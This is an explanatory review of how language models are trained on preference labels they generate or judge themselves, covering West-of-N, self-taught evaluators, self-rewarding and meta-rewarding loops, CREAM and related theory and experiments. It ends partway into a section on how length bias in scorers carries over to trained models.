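Their solution is to use the worst of the first five answers as the loser and the best of all the answers as the winner. The worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, not two as they intended, but the results above suggest this makes little difference. With this method, win rates rose fairly steadily up to 200 samples for all four models, apart from a slight drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

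The gain looks smaller when compared with an outside result. The researchers who popularised the five-sample recipe reported 48.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, three points more than Xiao and colleagues got when they repeated it. The improved method reached 49.1% with 400 samples, less than a point above the published figure with 80 times as many answers. The finding that the very worst answer makes a bad loser is better supported, because it comes from comparisons within the same experiments.

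### Whether reward models need the same advice

DPO and reward modelling share the same form of loss, so very easy pairs eventually add little to the training of either a policy or a reward model. Very bad losers may still be more useful to a reward model. A policy gains little from learning to avoid answers it would write once in 200 attempts, but a reward model has to give such answers a low score because reinforcement learning may otherwise find them and make them common.

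Direct tests on reward models do not show the harm that Xiao and colleagues found. In the UltraFeedback experiment with correct labels, using the worst answer as the loser beat using a random one when pairs were scarce and did about equally well when they were plentiful. That experiment tested N only up to 16. West-of-N used N = 64 and an imperfect scorer, and again the worst loser gave higher accuracy than a random one.

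A third test seems to point the other way. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, looked for the most useful answer pairs to label when labels are expensive. They argue for pairs with moderate differences, since a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to

(difference in features)² × p(1 − p)

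where p is the chance that the first answer wins. A larger difference makes the first factor bigger and the second smaller. If answers differ in only one feature, the most informative gap is about 2.4, at which the better answer wins 92% of the time. A gap of 6 provides a fifth as much information, and a gap of 0.5 about an eighth.

The experiments compared eight ways of choosing pairs on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts, using answers from three language models of two to eight billion parameters. A separate reward model labelled the pairs in place of humans. Choosing pairs by this measure of information produced better and more stable reward models than the alternatives, including choosing the pairs with the largest predicted difference in score.

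The result doesn't transfer directly to self-labelling, because its labels came from an outside source. Pairs the current model is unsure about are among the most useful to send to an independent labeller, but among the worst for the model to label on its own.

None of these studies trained a reward model on self-labelled pairs with the loser two standard deviations below the average. A developer who has already sampled and scored 64 answers could test this without sampling or scoring any more. Switching to this loser would also add few wrong labels. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, about 99% of labels at N = 64 are correct whether the loser is the worst answer or an answer two standard deviations below the average. This falls to about 89% when the loser is an average answer, which may be why random losers did worse for West-of-N.

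## How do self-taught evaluators make their pairs, and how well do they judge?

A self-taught evaluator is a judge that learns from pairs in which one answer is worse by design. A language model answers a question, then writes a good answer to a slightly different question, which is used as the rejected answer to the original. West-of-N instead uses a scorer to label its pairs. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) used such constructed pairs to raise a judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.4% to 88.3% without human preference labels. The judge's agreement with human judgments rose by only one point on one test and by between five and six points on another.

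### A good answer to the wrong question

The judge reads a question and two answers, writes out its reasons and then names the better answer. The team at Meta started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the *seed model*. The questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A second model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, sorted them by type, and the team kept 20,582 that called for reasoning because it expected these to be challenging.

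Mixtral answered each question normally, and this became the chosen answer. The team then showed Mixtral the question and this answer, and asked it to write a closely related question with a different meaning, followed by a high-quality answer to that new question. For the egg question from the first section, the modified question might be "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk?" and the answer "Six minutes at a steady boil, then straight into cold water." This answers the modified question well but doesn't help the original asker, who wants a firm yolk.

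A judge biased toward long answers can't mislabel pairs in their favour, because it doesn't assign the labels as the scorer in best-versus-worst selection does. The labels also contain information the judge lacks, since the developer knows which question each answer addresses and the judge has to infer it.

### Fifteen attempts at each judgment

Constructing a pair this way shows which answer is better but not why, and this kind of judge must also learn to write reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore had the current judge write 15 judgments of each pair at a temperature of 0.7. They used *rejection sampling*, discarding judgments whose verdict disagreed with the label and picking one of the rest at random as a training example. If all 15 disagreed, they dropped the pair. They also balanced the examples so that the better answer came first as often as second.

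They then trained the seed model to write the selected judgments, and the resulting judge wrote the judgments for the next round. They ran five rounds, each starting again from the seed model's weights. They expected the training set to grow as the judge improved, because a better judge would reach the right verdict on harder pairs.

Allowing 15 attempts makes the filter lenient. If the judge agrees with a pair's label only 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of 15 judgments agrees is 1 − 0.8^15, or 96%, so the pair is nearly always kept. Training then pushes the judge towards a verdict it usually rejects, whereas labelling the pair by the judge's own majority vote would have pushed it the other way. This is how the method avoids the fixed point that limits ordinary self-training.

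The name "self-taught" is slightly inaccurate, because a second model, Mixtral, wrote both the answers and the judgments for the first round. That round raised the RewardBench score by 8.5 points to 83.9%. When Llama wrote both instead, the score reached 81.4%, so about six of those points didn't depend on a second model.

### Five rounds on RewardBench

The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two rows come from a judge that learned from human labels instead, in the same way.

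| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
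| Human labels, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

The first round accounted for about two-thirds of the overall gain. The seed model's four category scores average 76.1 rather than 75.4, so the overall gain may be slightly smaller than it looks. Nearly all of it came from Chat Hard and Safety. Reasoning peaked in round three and finished only 2.5 points above the seed model, even though every training question came from the reasoning category. Taking the most common of 32 verdicts raised the final score a little further, to 88.7%.

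The score on Chat Hard rose by 25 points, whereas PairRM's had fallen by ten when it learned from its own labels. This may be partly because the benchmark resembles the training data. About half of Chat Hard comes from parts of LLMBar, an older test set in which the worse answer responds to a similar question instead of the one asked. A judge that had learned little besides how to spot this fault would still do well on those pairs.

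The Safety gain is also hard to interpret. Training on pairs made from coding questions raised the Safety score from 69.2% to 85.3% in one round, though those pairs presumably contain little about harmful requests. But when Llama judged Mixtral's answers to the usual reasoning questions, the score reached only 72.8%. The training probably changed how the judge applied what it had already learned about safety, and small changes to the training setup could undo much of the gain.

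### Agreement with people

MT-Bench contains human comparisons of chatbot answers. On the pairs where people had a preference, the seed model agreed with them 77.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 79.0% after one round, but later rounds did not raise it further. It dipped to 77.5% and was back to 78.9% after five. GPT-4 reached 79.1%, so there may not have been much room for improvement.

The judge improved more on HelpSteer2, from 65.5% to 71.0%. If a verdict counts only when the judge reaches it with the answers in both orders, the scores drop to 56.5% and 60.6%. Order also mattered on RewardBench, where the fifth-round judge was right 91.1% of the time when the better answer came second but 85.5% when it came first, despite the balanced training set.

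### Constructed pairs against human labels

HelpSteer2 also has a training set of about 10,000 human annotations. Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure on it, using the human labels to decide which judgments to keep. Training with human labels scored higher than training on self-made pairs after one round (85.6% against 83.9%) but lower after four (87.0% against 87.7%).

That small lead is weak evidence that constructed pairs are better than human ones. It came from Chat and Chat Hard, while human labels led to scores three points higher on Reasoning and one point higher on Safety. The number and type of questions also differed. The results suggest that a developer with a capable seed model and no preference labels can do about as well on this benchmark as one with 10,000 annotations.

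Combining human labels with constructed pairs didn't clearly help. After one round, judges trained on mixtures scored between 83.3% and 85.8%, compared with 85.6% for human labels alone. In another test, a judge first trained on the human labels wrote the judgments for the constructed pairs. This raised the first-round score to 87.0% but not the final score, which was 86.6% after a second round.

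### What the construction keeps out and what it lets in

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, having the model rewrite its first answer to be less helpful, correct or coherent, or more wordy. The resulting judge scored 80.7%, against 83.8% for the judge trained with answers to modified questions. They don't explain the difference, but deliberately worsened answers probably contain obvious flaws that a judge can learn to recognise without reading the question. An answer to a modified question is the model's best effort, so the judge has to compare it with what the user asked.

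The construction can still produce wrong labels, because an answer to the modified question may also answer the original. In one of the team's training examples, the user wants the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers give 35%, using the same calculation and almost the same words. The judge gives both full marks on four criteria, then prefers the first because "percentage difference" is a more specific term than "percentage calculation". Training on this example teaches the judge to invent a reason for preferring one of two equally good answers.

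Rejection sampling removes few of these pairs because it keeps a pair if even one of the judge's 15 judgments supports the label. This allows correct labels to correct the judge's errors, but it also lets wrong labels through. If a label is wrong and the judge recognises this 90% of the time, the chance that at least one judgment supports the wrong label is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%.

A second weakness is that the judge can find the better answer in most pairs by checking which one addresses the question. It is trained on fewer pairs where both answers are relevant but one contains a mistake, or where both are correct but differ in tone. People often have to make such choices, which may be why agreement on MT-Bench hardly changed.

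The filter also removes some of the pairs that would most help the judge. If a strong bias leaves the judge a 1% chance of reaching the right verdict on a pair, all 15 attempts fail 86% of the time and the filter discards the pair. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) warns that repeated rounds could amplify the first model's biases. Since the judge doesn't choose the labels, the amplification would have to come from which pairs survive the filter and the reasons the judge gives for its verdicts.

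*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside model to filter out wrongly labeled pairs. The method starts with answers already labeled pass or fail on a criterion such as safety or correctness. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two in both orders, and the pair stays only if both verdicts match the intended one. Between 85% and 99% of the original answers, depending on the criterion, ended up in an accepted pair.

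Adding these pairs to the original training data raised the average score of a small judge, Qwen3-8B, from 87.9 to 90.4 out of 100. This looks promising, but the pairs doubled the number of training examples, and the experiments don't test the method without the checker. The method also needs labelled answers to start from, so it can't replace human labels as self-taught evaluators are meant to.

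### Judges that look at images

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A single model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, wrote the answers, deliberately made some of them worse and judged the pairs.

For descriptions and other long answers, the model changed one or two details and kept the style and length the same. In one example, a downtown of modern skyscrapers became a suburb of colonial buildings. For questions with short answers, the model answered each question 16 times. If at least five answers agreed, the most common one became the chosen answer and a different one, picked at random, became the rejected answer. This second method relies on agreement among the model's own answers, so it is closer to ordinary self-labelling than to labelling by construction.

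Lin and colleagues kept a pair only if the judge reached the right verdict in both orders. They also trained each judge from the previous one instead of restarting from the seed model. The share of pairs that passed rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round. A judge guessing at random in each order would pass 25% of the time, so the first judge did worse than guessing, perhaps because it often favoured whichever answer came first.

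A growing share shows that the judge agrees more often with the construction, which it could do by learning how the model damages answers. Separate benchmarks are a better test:

| Judge | VL-RewardBench (%) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | Safety part of Multimodal RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3 | 49.9 | 31.7 |
| Round 1 | 45.2 | 51.9 | 28.9 |
| Round 2 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 30.4 |
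| Round 3 | 48.8 | 53.8 | 30.7 |
| Round 4 | 53.8 | 53.9 | 32.9 |

On VL-RewardBench, the 11-billion-parameter judge scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.6%) and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model (53.9%). But every item is a choice between two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The training mostly turned a judge that was often misled into one slightly better than chance. On Multimodal RewardBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.1%, far higher than the trained judge.

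Safety barely improved and stayed well below 50%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs, which included no deliberately toxic or biased answers. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit easily with the text-only judge, whose Safety score had jumped after training on coding questions.

The team also tried choosing the better short answer from an answer key instead of by majority vote, but majority voting gave better judges. This was partly because more of the majority-vote pairs passed the filter, though a smaller gap remained when both sets were the same size. Lin and colleagues suspect that a judge can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. In one case, a judge comparing two transcriptions of a number in an image picked the correct one because it also described the font and layout, and missed the error in the other number. Such lucky verdicts may be more common on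 hard questions, which majority voting tends to leave out of the data but an answer key keeps in.

Some evidence suggests that the reasoning improved over the rounds. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the reasons from later rounds were better in 11 and those from early rounds were better in two. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

### Reinforcement learning on constructed pairs

Rejection sampling trains the judge to imitate judgments that reached the right verdict and discards the rest. *JudgePanel* (2026) criticises judges trained this way, including self-taught evaluators, for memorising patterns instead of reasoning flexibly. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes several judgments of a pair and gets a reward for each correct verdict. Training then makes the judgments that score above the group's average more likely and the others less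 likely.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 22,000 constructed pairs. In 17,000 of them, the worse answer responded to a modified question, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The other 5,000 used mathematics problems, and the worse solution reached the wrong final answer. The table compares the J1 judges with their starting models and with EvalPlanner, a judge trained on the same pairs with DPO. The human votes come from users of Chatbot Arena. In the last column, one answer in each pair is objectively right.

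| Judge | RewardBench (%) | Human votes (%) | Objectively right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.5 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 83.0 | 55.5 | 53.0 |
| J1, 8B | 85.7 | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 85.4 | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 93.8 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| J1, 70B | 93.3 | 66.3 | 72.9 |

Reinforcement learning clearly beat DPO at the smaller size. At the larger size, the two were about equal on RewardBench, and J1 was almost three points better at recognising correct answers. Compared with its starting model, the larger J1 gained eight points on RewardBench but only 0.4 points in agreement with human votes, which could be chance. The earlier MT-Bench result was similar. Constructed pairs can make a strong judge much better at finding definite faults but not much better at predicting which answer people like.

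As with rejection sampling, the judge learns nothing from a pair if all its judgments of that pair are wrong, because none of them beats the group's average. Answer order also remained a problem. The 70-billion-parameter J1 changed its verdict on 22% of the objectively gradable pairs when the answers were swapped. A version that scored one answer at a time avoided this, but it sometimes gave both answers the same score. It learned from the same pairs, earning a reward when the better answer got the higher score, so constructed pairs can also train the kind of pointwise model that West-of-N produces. According to *JudgePanel*, J1's code and trained models were still unreleased as of August 2026, which makes the results harder to check.

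### Labels by agreement

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues at Baidu, 2026) also used reinforcement learning, but returned to labels supplied by the judge. It took answer pairs from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, and replaced the human labels with a vote that combines the judge's current and past verdicts.

To label a pair, the method adds two averages, one over eight new judgments by the judge and one over the labels the pair received in earlier rounds. Each judgment or label is −1 if it favours the first answer and +1 if it favours the second. If five judgments favour the first answer and three the second, their average is −0.25. If three earlier labels were +1 and one was −1, their average is 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the new label is +1, even though most of the new judgments favour the first answer. If the sum is zero, the pair contributes nothing to the judge's training in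 that round.

The stored labels make it harder for a temporary change in the judge to alter the judge's training signal. Labels from a fixed earlier checkpoint similarly stabilised the mathematics model above. ConsistRM also gives a small bonus to correct judgments whose written reasons are most similar to the other reasons given for the same pair. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Average of five benchmarks (%) | Human votes (%) |
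|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 63.8 |
| Human labels | 72.5 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote of current judgments | 71.7 | 65.0 |
| Current judgments and stored labels | 72.2 | 64.8 |
| The same, with the bonus for similar reasons | 73.5 | 67.7 |

The full method beat human labels by one point on average, but without the bonus, self-made labels scored 0.3 points lower than human ones. The human-label version had no such bonus, which might have improved its score too. The two kinds of label therefore appear to have worked about equally well.

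Its effect is also uncertain. Removing the stored labels but keeping the bonus gave 70.4%, lower than both the untrained model and the plain majority vote. The bonus therefore seems to raise the score by 1.3 points with stored labels and lower it by the same amount without them. The two parts may depend on each other, or results may vary by about a point between runs. On a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, the full method improved the average by 1.6 points over human labels but did one point worse on human votes.

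The self-made labels agreed with the human ones 80% of the time at the start and 91.5% after 320 training steps. Removing the pairs with wrong labels and retraining changed the average only from 73.5% to 73.3%, so the remaining errors did little measurable harm.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to help choose the training pairs. Before training, they removed every pair on which all eight judgments matched the human label, because the judge had little left to learn from it. They kept pairs on which all eight were wrong. A developer without human labels couldn't tell these two groups apart and would have to keep both or discard both.

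## What happens when one model both writes and judges the answers?

The model's answers usually improve for a few rounds, at least as rated by other language models. Yuan and colleagues reported that its judging also improved slightly, but a later test with a smaller model found no lasting improvement. With small models, the answers can stop improving or get worse. Several teams have had better results by also training the model to judge or by relying less on its labels. Their methods still depend on the model's own judgments, whereas self-taught evaluators learn from pairs labeled according to how the answers were made.

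### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The grading examples used Open Assistant questions for which people had ranked several answers. A language model wrote reasons and a score for each answer, and the team kept the gradings that matched the human ranking.

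The loop then worked as follows:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer out of five, three times, and the team averaged the grades. The grading instructions covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest-graded answer became the chosen one and the lowest-graded the rejected one. If they tied, which means that all four answers had the same grade, the team dropped the prompt.
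5. DPO trained the model on these pairs, and the new model started the next round.

Each pair contains the best and worst of N = 4 answers. Unlike in West-of-N, one model uses the same weights to write and judge the answers, so every update to the writer also changes the judge. The DPO rounds add no human labels.

Yuan and colleagues count the initial training as round 1, so only two of their three rounds use DPO, on 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. The table shows how often the judge ranked two answers the same way people had, and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.

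| Model | Judge's accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human-written answers only | 65.1 | – |
| Round 1, with grading examples added | 78.7 | 9.94 |
| Round 2 | 80.4 | 15.38 |
| Round 3 | 81.7 | 20.44 |

Most of the improvement in judging came from the grading examples, which relied on human rankings. The two rounds of self-rewarding added only three points. The grading examples also helped the model produce enough usable training pairs. Without them, it gave most answers a 4 and sometimes ignored the required format, leaving only 541 usable pairs for the first DPO round and 429 for the second. Its answers still improved, but by much less.

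The win rate doubled over the two DPO rounds. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models' answers, although these had become more than twice as long. Performance did not improve similarly on tests with right answers. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on the GSM8K school mathematics problems and from 57.5% to 53.1% on the ARC-Challenge science questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the loop mainly helps the model make better use of what it already knows.

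During each round of DPO, the team also had an outside model, Claude 2, compare answers from successive checkpoints to decide when to stop training.

### Why would the judging improve?

The grading improved, which is surprising because the DPO rounds contained no examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions in general should also get better at applying a grading scale.

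Another possible reason is that the writer and the judge share weights. DPO makes the model more likely to write answers with the features it graded highly, and those features may then count for more when it grades. Its later grades would then agree more with its earlier ones, but not necessarily with human opinion.

The evidence that judging improved is weak. The test set had 541 graded answers, an average of 2.85 per prompt, which makes fewer than 200 prompts and roughly 500 pairs, so the three-point gain in accuracy amounts to about 15 pairs. On a test of this size, chance can move an accuracy of 80% by three or four points, although comparing two models on the same pairs reduces the noise somewhat. The rank correlation with human judgments rose from 0.28 to 0.35, which is more encouraging. But of the answers that got a perfect grade, the share that people had ranked first rose from 41.5%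 to 44.3% and then fell to 43.2%.

The wording of the grading instructions affected accuracy far more than self-rewarding did. For the model trained on no grading examples, replacing the additive scale with a multiple-choice one cut accuracy from 65.1% to 26.6%. Yuan and colleagues tested the loop in a single setting and call their results preliminary.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that the loop stalls early because the model isn't directly trained to judge. To fix this, the paper gives the model a third job as *meta-judge*, comparing two of its own gradings of the same answer.

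The team first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer 11 times. To train the model's writing, the team paired a high-graded answer with a low-graded one, choosing a shorter answer as the winner when grades were close.

To train the model as a judge, the team took the answer whose 11 grades varied most, since its grading was the least certain. The meta-judge compared the gradings two at a time, in both orders, and the team ranked them from the results. The best and worst gradings became a preference pair. The team then used DPO to train the model on these pairs and on pairs of best and worst answers.

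The table compares this method with plain self-rewarding, which used the same length rule. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for length. Human agreement is the share of Open Assistant pairs on which the judge agreed with people, counting ties as half.

| Round | Win rate, plain loop (%) | Win rate, meta-rewarding (%) | Human agreement, plain loop (%) | Human agreement, meta-rewarding (%) |
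|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 22.9%. Meta-rewarding raised it by 16.5 points, and the plain loop, which doesn't train the judge, raised it by 12.6. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and the plain loop at 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

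By the end, neither judge agreed with people more than it had at the start. The plain loop's judge never rose more than a point above its starting agreement, so the improvement that Yuan and colleagues reported did not recur with this model. Meta-rewarding helped in the second round, but the gain had disappeared by the fourth. The team suspects that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, which had become less like the human-written ones in the test. That may be right, but it would be hard to confirm without new human labels. The test set also has only 190 prompts, so some of the changes between rounds could be due to chance.

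The meta-judge became less reliable. When two gradings gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. Learning from these choices pushed the judge towards higher grades, and its average rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five in two rounds. When nearly every answer gets close to full marks, it is hard to tell from the grades which is better. The team trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds, but trained its writing in all four.

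A meta-judge with the same weights as the judge probably has many of the same biases. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared biases as an unsolved problem.

### Trusting the labels less

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that the loop goes wrong because it treats every label as certain, even when two answers are about equally good. Their method softens the labels according to how well the current model agrees with the previous one.

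They worked with Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about seven billion parameters, which were poor at grading answers from written instructions. They therefore used a score that DPO training provides automatically:

implied score of y = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

Here π is the current model and π₀ is the initial one. An answer scores highly if training has made it much more probable.

In CREAM, the model writes five answers to each prompt, and both the current and the previous model rank them. Suppose the two models order eight of the ten possible pairs the same way, and average agreement over all prompts is also 80%. CREAM then trains on each best-versus-worst pair with 80% of the weight on the original label and 20% on the reversed one. This loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning, so training stops widening the gap between the two answers once the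 model reaches that point.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions after two rounds of preference training. The third row uses one fixed amount of softening, which the team chose by hand.

| Training | Llama-3 (%) | Llama-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 80.24 | 49.35 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.71 | 40.08 |
| Fixed softening | 81.29 | 49.95 |
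| CREAM | 83.37 | 50.51 |
| Labels from an outside reward model and answer keys | 82.12 | 59.35 |

Plain self-rewarding lowered Llama-2's score by nine points. CREAM prevented this drop, but so did softening the labels by a fixed amount, which suggests that Llama-2 benefited mainly from avoiding overconfidence. Measuring agreement made more of a difference for Llama-3.

CREAM averages agreement over all prompts and applies the result to every pair. A clear win therefore gets the same soft label as a near-tie, even though near-ties motivated the method.

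Successive models can also agree without being accurate. Under CREAM, agreement rose from 73% of pairs to 92%, while the model's accuracy at ranking answers stayed at or below 70%. A model with an unchanging bias towards long answers would agree perfectly with its earlier version. Llama-2 scored almost nine points higher with the outside labels than with CREAM, so for this weaker model, better labels mattered much more than caution about bad ones.

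### Requiring two scores to agree

A self-rewarding model can compare answers by judging them from written instructions or by using the implied score from DPO. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B with the plain self-rewarding loop and found that the two methods disagreed on about half of the pairs, roughly what would be expected by chance.

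The method trains the model's two roles, writer and judge, to agree on which of two answers is better. Each role gives a probability that the first answer is better. If one role gives either answer a probability of at least 70%, training pulls the other role's prediction towards it. Another term in the training objective rewards confident predictions, because otherwise the roles could agree by always giving 50%. The model then learns to write better answers only from pairs on which the two roles agree. The method also averages the judge's verdict over two sets of instructions and both answer orders, and penalises length.

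After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. The plain loop began and ended at about 10.7%, and training with a strong outside reward model reached 15.9%. Accuracy on GSM8K and on a broad knowledge test hardly changed, so the improvement was mainly in the kind of chat answers that GPT-4 judged.

Labels can be more accurate when the two methods agree. Suppose each method is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 36% of pairs and both are wrong on 16%, so when they agree, they are right 69% of the time. They disagree on the other 48%, close to the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured. On RewardBench, the labels on which the two methods agreed were more accurate than those from either method alone.

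This benefit depends on the two making independent mistakes, and training them to agree makes their mistakes less independent. Accuracy on the agreed pairs still stayed higher than with the plain loop. The win rate was 18.5% after the second round. When the team repeated the third round, the win rate was 22.7% without the agreement training and 22.4% without the filter, so most of the third round's gain didn't depend on either component alone.

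### What the 2026 theory proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of the loop's success. Their model doesn't grade answers from instructions. Its reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that it already gives that answer:

r(y) = log π(y | x)

Maximising this reward, with a penalty for drifting from the current model, raises each answer's probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the power is two. The probabilities become about 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and 87%, 11% and 2% after another. The most likely answer gains probability whether or not it is right. For example, if the model's most common advice for a firm egg yolk is to boil the egg for four minutes, which is too short, training will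 make it give that advice more often.

The theory describes the model before training by κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability the model gives its most likely answer. κ₀ is large when these probabilities are low. One theorem shows that, in the hardest cases, after a single round of training on n samples, the model gives its most likely answer a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts that grows with √(κ₀/n).

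The main theorem covers T rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the model still gives its likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

In this formula, c is the lowest probability the model assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. Only the last term depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If n is 10,000 and c is 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds let a model overcome a poor start.

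Because c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, so the last term in the formula is never larger than the term before it. Even unlimited rounds can therefore at most halve the bound compared with one round. Extra rounds may help more in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

The bound is also weak for long answers. If the likeliest answer has 100 words and the model gives each word a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%. If c equals that probability, δ is one half and γ is one, the bound falls below 10% only with about 15 million samples per round.

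A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns the model's confidence in its own most likely answer, not whether people would prefer that answer. Confidence and human preference go together when the model is usually right, as it may be on problems it has practised. The theorem also doesn't cover the loop that Yuan and colleagues ran, because a model can give a low grade to an answer it was very likely to write.

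### Collapse under longer training

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains for longer on rewards derived from its own answers. They trained Qwen and Llama models of up to eight billion parameters with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, science problems and graph puzzles.

One reward, *self-certainty*, was higher when the model was more confident in its answer, similar to the reward in the theory. With this reward, performance collapsed in every setting. The other reward, a majority vote of the model's own answers, helped only Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematical text. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single answer.

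A model that always gives the same wrong answer is fully confident in it, so this collapse would count as a success under the theorem. A partly wrong answer key did much less harm than having none. The Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the key's answers were wrong.

The starting model mattered a great deal. Llama-3.2-3B failed with majority voting at first, but improved once the team had trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not make majority voting work. Rahman and colleagues conclude that success depends largely on what a model has learned before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the theory predicts that the starting model's influence fades.

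These experiments don't directly test self-rewarding with a judge that writes out its reasons, and they used models much smaller than Llama 2 70B. Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of DPO and stopped each one early, so we can't tell from their experiment whether such a judge would prevent the same collapse.

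## Does the retrained model keep its scorer's preferences, and would benchmarks show it?

The retrained model usually keeps any preference that affects many labels, such as one for long answers, and may strengthen it, because training on those labels teaches any consistent preference in them. Benchmarks can miss this, since a reward model's accuracy can rise while its bias grows. Few studies have measured a model's bias before and after it trained on its own labels. Most of the evidence comes from policies trained on a judge's verdicts and from studies of the judges themselves.

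### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose people would prefer a concise answer to a padded one in 70 of 100 similar pairs. If 25 of the labels are flipped at random, the concise answers still win about 60. A reward model needs more pairs to detect the smaller lead, but with enough of them it learns the right order. If a scorer's preference for longer answers causes all 25 errors, they all go against the concise answers, which then win only 45. Training on more pairs then strengthens the reward model's preference for padded answers.

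*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in labels from human raters whose condition at the time shifts their judgements. Neural networks often learn well despite random errors, even many of them, but standard training doesn't remove systematic ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a reward model fits labels with a systematic shift exactly, its scores contain the whole shift.

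*PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judge models with human annotators in several languages, gives a rough idea of how much judges favor longer answers. When people rated two answers as equally good but a judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. A reward model that fitted such labels exactly would score the longer answer log(0.687/0.313), or 0.79, higher than an equally good shorter one.

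### A scorer that likes length

The effect of N is easiest to see with a made-up scorer:

score = quality + 0.5 × length

Quality and length are both in standard deviations, and they vary independently among the policy's answers. People care only about quality. For best-versus-worst pairs, the labels come out as follows:

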